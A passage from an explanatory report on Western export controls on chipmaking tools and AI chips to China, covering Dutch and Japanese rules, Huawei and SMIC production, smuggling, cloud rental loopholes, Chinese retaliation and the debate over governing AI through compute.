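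Kendler said the United States would propose its new controls on chipmaking tools to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls. But the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so the United States negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its terms.

### The Dutch controls

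ASML makes two advanced kinds of lithography machine. It is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It has been unable to sell them to China since 2019 (Fortune, 2024) because the Dutch government withheld an export licence under American pressure. The new argument was over the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Chinese fabs already had many of these.

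The best DUV machines, which shine 193 nm light through a film of water, can print lines about 80 nm apart, centre to centre, in a single exposure. A 7 nm-class chip needs some lines about 40 nm apart. ("7 nm" is the name of a generation and does not measure anything on the chip.) Engineers make these more closely spaced lines by multi-patterning. They can print one set of lines and then a second set halfway between them, or they can coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the line, leaving the two films as a pair of finer lines.

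Every extra exposure has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, or the circuit fails. The Dutch government used this alignment accuracy to decide which machines to control. From September 1, 2023, it required an export licence for water-immersion DUV machines that align layers to within 1.5 nm. The rule covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. It did not cover the slightly less accurate NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, although fabs can also use the NXT:1980i to make 7 nm-class chips.

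The following month, the 2023 US update claimed jurisdiction over the two older models when they were bound for advanced Chinese fabs, even if they contained only a trace of American content. In September 2024 the Netherlands brought both models under its own licensing system, and in April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment.

Liesje Schreinemacher, the trade minister who announced the first measure, justified it on national security grounds and avoided naming China. She wanted to keep Dutch technology out of advanced weapons, avoid strategic dependence on other countries and preserve the Netherlands' technological lead. Her successor, Reinette Klever, said in 2024 that technological progress had increased the security risks of exporting the older machines.

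### Japan's 23 categories

Japan's controls took effect on July 23, 2023 and covered more steps of chip manufacturing. They included 11 categories of equipment for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Exporters need an individual licence to ship to most of the world, including China, but can use a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and territories.

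Yasutoshi Nishimura, the trade minister, said that Japan was meeting its responsibility as a technological nation to prevent military use and did not have a particular country in mind. The list of 42 makes the second claim hard to believe. Still, the rule did not name China, which left Japan room to approve sales there. Neither ally copied the American ban on supplying ordinary items to advanced fabs or the American restriction on US citizens.

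### Buying before the deadlines

Chinese fabs had time to buy machines before the Dutch controls took full effect. The Dutch government announced its plan in March 2023, and ASML held licences to ship the newly controlled machines until the end of that year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. Shortly before January 1, 2024, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for two of the newest DUV models, which stopped a few final deliveries.

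Stockpiling accounted for only part of these purchases. ASML said it was filling old orders that it had been too busy to meet, and that most of the machines would make less advanced chips. The buying continued into 2024, and China's share was 49 percent in the first quarter. A US House committee later calculated that Chinese companies spent $38 billion that year with the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, 66 percent more than in 2022.

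Machines also need spare parts and regular repair, so suppliers keep some influence after a sale. Fortune reported in April 2024 that the Biden administration was pressing the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that China had bought before the Dutch controls.

### The Mate 60 Pro

On August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had made the processor with a 7 nm-class process. This was well beyond the 14 nm limit, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

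But SMIC had reached this level before the October 7 rule. In July 2022 TechInsights found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. SMIC also did not need EUV, since TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 with DUV machines and multi-patterning. Bloomberg later reported that SMIC had used tools from Applied Materials and Lam that it obtained before October 2022. The phone therefore provides little evidence about whether China could replace foreign tools, but it does show that SMIC could keep its advanced lines running for a year under the controls and make a complex chip in commercial volume.

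Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that she had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale". Huawei went on to sell millions of phones with such chips, so her doubt proved wrong for phone processors. It was more reasonable for AI chips, which are much larger. If a process leaves 0.2 random defects per square centimetre, the share of chips without a defect is e<sup>−0.2A</sup>, where A is the chip's area in square centimetres. The phone processor measures about 1.07 square centimetres, so 81 percent would have no defects. Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip measures about 6.65, so only 26 percent would have none. Designers can switch off faulty parts and sell some of the defective chips, but a poor process still reduces the yield of large chips far more.

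SMIC has advanced beyond its 2022 level despite the controls, but its progress at the leading edge has been slow. In December 2025, TechInsights found that SMIC had made a newer Huawei phone processor with a denser process, which still fell short of the 5 nm technology TSMC introduced in 2020.

### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips for 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each 910C contains two.

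TSMC made some of the dies outside China for a Chinese company, Sophgo, apparently without knowing that they would end up with Huawei. CSIS put the number at more than two million. Chips sold in 2025 are therefore a poor measure of what SMIC could make. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024, and in June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list.

Memory is the other bottleneck. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, which cut Huawei off from the latest memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, might produce about two million stacks in 2026. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips. This is well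 below the number Huawei planned to make, so it would need large remaining stocks of memory to make up the difference. Huawei has since designed its own memory for its newer Ascend 950 chips but has disclosed little about production, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

Demand is growing faster than Huawei can supply it. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, four-fifths of Kessler's ceiling for Huawei's entire 2025 output. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce. At its annual conference in September 2026, it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward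 again*).

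## Effects on Chinese AI and the debate over governing AI through chips

Chinese developers have always had alternatives to Huawei's chips. They also use American chips bought while sales were legal, smuggled chips, and chips rented in data centres abroad. Analysts add these up in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. The unit is a better measure of capacity for training models than for running them. It counts an H20 as only 0.15 of an H100, even though the H20 runs finished models well.

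*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China has computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
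| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

A colleague who estimated how much computing China's AI services need also arrived at 2.8 million, without seeing the first result. The match is weak evidence because, as ChinaTalk admits, the second method involved even more guessing.

Much of the Chinese-designed supply also came from abroad. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000. The Huawei chips behind that figure contain about 1.9 million dies, fewer than TSMC unknowingly made for the company.

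### Chips bought before the deadlines

Chinese customers legally bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, 237,000 A800s and H800s in the following year, and 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. The A800s and H800s, sold before Washington corrected its original threshold, equal about 155,000 H100s in computing power, or a third of the total China bought legally.

These figures come largely from company accounts and are the most reliable of the four. They do not show how much of the buying was a rush to beat a deadline. The best evidence of a rush is an August 2023 Financial Times report that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. The 2023 update took effect before those 2024 deliveries were due.

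### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, used two methods. It listed the publicly alleged cases of diverted chips, discounted them for false allegations and failed deliveries, and scaled up the result on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handled, which gave 700,000.

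The detection rate is largely a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. Two cases also make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but explicitly trace only $510 million of them to China in the indictment. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

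ChinaTalk's lower estimate and Epoch's both build on an earlier CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, so ChinaTalk's is not an independent check. Trade records offer a separate clue. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so enforcement has to happen elsewhere, and it has been slow. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. *Recursive Self-Denial*, from Rhodium Group, a firm that sells research on China, cites reports that Commerce had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

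### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use an H100 in Malaysia without importing it by renting it through a cloud service. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) pointed out that the October 7 rule did not cover such services. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries still need a licence to receive the chips. They could generally rent the same chips from another owner without a licence.

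The US government may have deliberately left Chinese companies able to rent advanced chips remotely. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that renting lets the government see what these companies are doing, keeps customers for American cloud providers and preserves US leverage. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip, but not to one already in China. The law was also unclear on remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

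ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms rent about a million H100-equivalents, a figure it reached by starting from known projects and applying a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The largest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for anyone to rent, which sets an upper limit on how many Chinese firms could be renting.

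ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on chips in overseas data centres, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This seems to overstate how much distance helps the US controls, since nearly all the traffic during training stays inside the data centre. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 regulates the renting of computing power indirectly, by restricting the supply of chips. Anyone who exports or transfers a controlled chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. By comparison, the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained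 its V3 model total about 32 million.

Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so operators can't avoid it by dividing one large cluster on paper. It also covers later changes of use, such as when an operator buys chips for European customers and then reassigns them to Chinese ones. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

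The rule still depends on what the seller knows. It also applies to exports, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that selling chips to an American company for a data centre in the United States is not an export. Chinese customers might therefore rent chips in the United States instead. The politics had also changed. Rhodium Group says that the Treasury, the most vocal opponent of broad controls in 2022, wrote and directed the new rule with the National Security Council.

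### How far behind Chinese AI is

Epoch AI's trade-based count shows that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including China's own chips. ChinaTalk's total implies that China's share is about 14 percent, or 9 percent without rented chips, which roughly agrees with Epoch AI's count.

The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models took an average of seven months to match American scores from 2023 to late 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford University's annual AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Both findings can be true, since a small difference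 in scores may take months to close.

The estimated lag also depends on the method. Because companies release models in jumps, scaling01 shows in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the estimate will be too long or too short depending on whether a Chinese model is compared with the next American model above it or below it. A more recent estimate from Epoch AI covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese. It finds that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

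A short lag does not show that the controls failed. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and America's sevenfold advantage in computing power carries over to them, Chinese models would trail by about 17 months. The observed lag is less than half of that, so something other than computing power is helping Chinese developers. They write efficient software and can learn from what the leaders publish. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tighter controls, has also accused them of extracting capabilities from American models and training on restricted chips. This evidence does not establish how long the lag would have been if China could have bought chips freely.

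The lag also measures only the gap between each country's best models, not how many people each country can serve. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chip shortages could explain part of that difference, but so could lower prices.

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Feith, a former Trump administration official who supports the controls, points to similar statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent.

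But shortages do not prove that the controls worked either. American developers also want more chips than they can get. And since 2025 Beijing has caused part of China's shortage by restricting H20 imports after Washington allowed them again and by holding up most of the H200s. Liang complained before these restrictions, so his complaint is better evidence of the US controls' effect than similar complaints in 2026. Even a real shortage would not show that the Chinese military, the target named in the rule, lacked chips, because it may need only a small share of the country's supply.

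### China's response

China's first formal response was a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on December 12, 2022. The United States agreed to talks but replied that the WTO could not review national security measures. Three days before the complaint, WTO panels had rejected that defence in disputes over American steel tariffs. But the complaint had little chance of changing the export controls, because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 and a losing government can therefore block a ruling by appealing it.

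China then took more damaging measures. In May 2023, its internet regulator announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Micron was a convenient target because Korean and Chinese companies sell similar memory.

In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its controls on lithography machines, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. Gallium is used in radar, 5G equipment and car chargers, according to MSCI's *Critical-Mineral Restrictions Reveal Hidden Risk* (2026). In December 2024, China banned sales of both metals to the United States, one day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. In April 2025, China restricted exports of seven rare earths, mainly in response to American tariffs.

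China went further in October 2025, claiming authority over foreign companies' products that contained Chinese minerals, much as the foreign direct product rule does for American technology. It suspended these measures soon afterwards. The United States in turn paused a rule that extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security* attributes the pause to Chinese pressure over rare earths. According to Rhodium Group, China took a similar step against Japan in February 2026, banning exports of goods with military uses to 20 Japanese firms and restricting what foreign companies could sell them. In June, The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reported that Chinese scientists had proposed export restrictions in 63 fields of technology.

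China has considerable leverage of its own. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, puts China's share of the rare earths needed for chipmaking at about 90 percent. *Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warns that Beijing seems ready to use such chokepoints more often. A wider break between the two countries would also hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

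### What China had already planned

China set up its first large national chip fund in 2014 and passed its export control law in 2020, so its drive for self-reliance and its legal tools for retaliation both predate the October 7 rule. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, goes too far in concluding that self-reliance is "not a response to U.S. policy". CSIS argues more convincingly that the controls sped up an existing policy and gained it the support of Chinese companies that had been less committed to it.

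Nvidia's loss of Chinese customers has the same mix of causes. Its share of AI chip sales in China fell from an estimated 95 percent to below 60 percent, and Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese makers to reach half the market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The US started the decline by banning sales of Nvidia's better chips and then, for three months in 2025, the H20, and China deepened it by telling data centres to buy Chinese chips.

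In September 2026, TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* based its claim on a South China Morning Post article, which drew on data from the bank Morgan Stanley. The bank had sorted 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 listings worked on a bottleneck technology, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. These figures show where investors' money is going, but not whether any of the companies has removed a bottleneck. Chinese regulators have also given such companies priority for listing since 2024.

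American companies have also borne costs. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) summarises a European Commission study in which US chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent while other countries' suppliers gained. Klement concludes that the bans failed to slow China, citing its 18 percent gain in global market share from 2017 to 2023, but most of that period came before the October 7 rule. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites a New York Federal Reserve study that also found significant costs for the American firms that make the protected technologies.

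### Why chips are a way to govern AI

Compute governance relies on chips being much easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy software in seconds, and researchers can move to other countries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that large clusters of chips are detectable, sellers can exclude buyers, officials can count the chips, and very few companies make them. Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, and TSMC makes most of the processors.

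Counting chips at the factory does not show where they are a year later. Exporters declare a buyer and a destination, but usually nobody checks after delivery. People discovered that 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips were missing only by going to its sites and counting.

Location checks could show roughly where a chip is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it and cannot be in Shenzhen. Members of Congress proposed making these checks compulsory in 2025. Nvidia has developed optional location-checking software but opposes any built-in means of switching chips off remotely. A location check also does not show who is using the chip. Finding that out would require cloud companies to identify their customers, a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024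 and ChinaTalk still advocates.

### Buying time or speeding up the race

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the best-known safety case for tight controls. According to Rhodium Group, the company expects AI systems that can build their successors without human help, and considers them dangerous enough to justify limiting the pace of development. On this view, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and restricting chips is a way to slow China without its consent.

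Washington could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits on both sides, and inspectors could use the chips to check compliance. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account. So far, though, the clearest bargain was in 2025, when China used minerals as leverage to win a pause in American controls.

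Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that tighter controls speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that takes funding from technology companies, also argues that the controls are undermining American leadership. *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025), by Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo, argues that restrictions intensify a dangerous contest and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. Triolo advises technology companies on China.

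Both main camps would profit from the policies they recommend. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one recent quarter. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and needs large numbers of chips, so controls weaken its rivals and leave more supply for American buyers. These interests don't make either side's argument wrong, but they are good reasons to look for evidence from other sources.

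The central question in the dispute is whether tighter controls would make China's own chip industry succeed. If they did, China would have a chip supply that no foreign government could restrict and that inspectors could see only with Beijing's consent. Rhodium Group compared projected US computing power in 2030 with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. If Washington lets China rent computing power through American cloud companies, the United States would have five times as much as Chinese firms if Chinese chipmaking goes badly and three times as much if it goes well. With strict enforcement, it would have 17 times as much if Chinese chipmaking goes badly and five times as much if it goes well.

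On these numbers, strict controls leave the United States further ahead whether China's chip industry succeeds or fails. But if strict controls caused that industry to succeed when it would otherwise have failed, the US lead would be fivefold under either policy, and the United States would have given up the revenue without increasing its lead. Epoch AI thinks the industry is unlikely to succeed this decade because Huawei lacks memory and advanced manufacturing. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.
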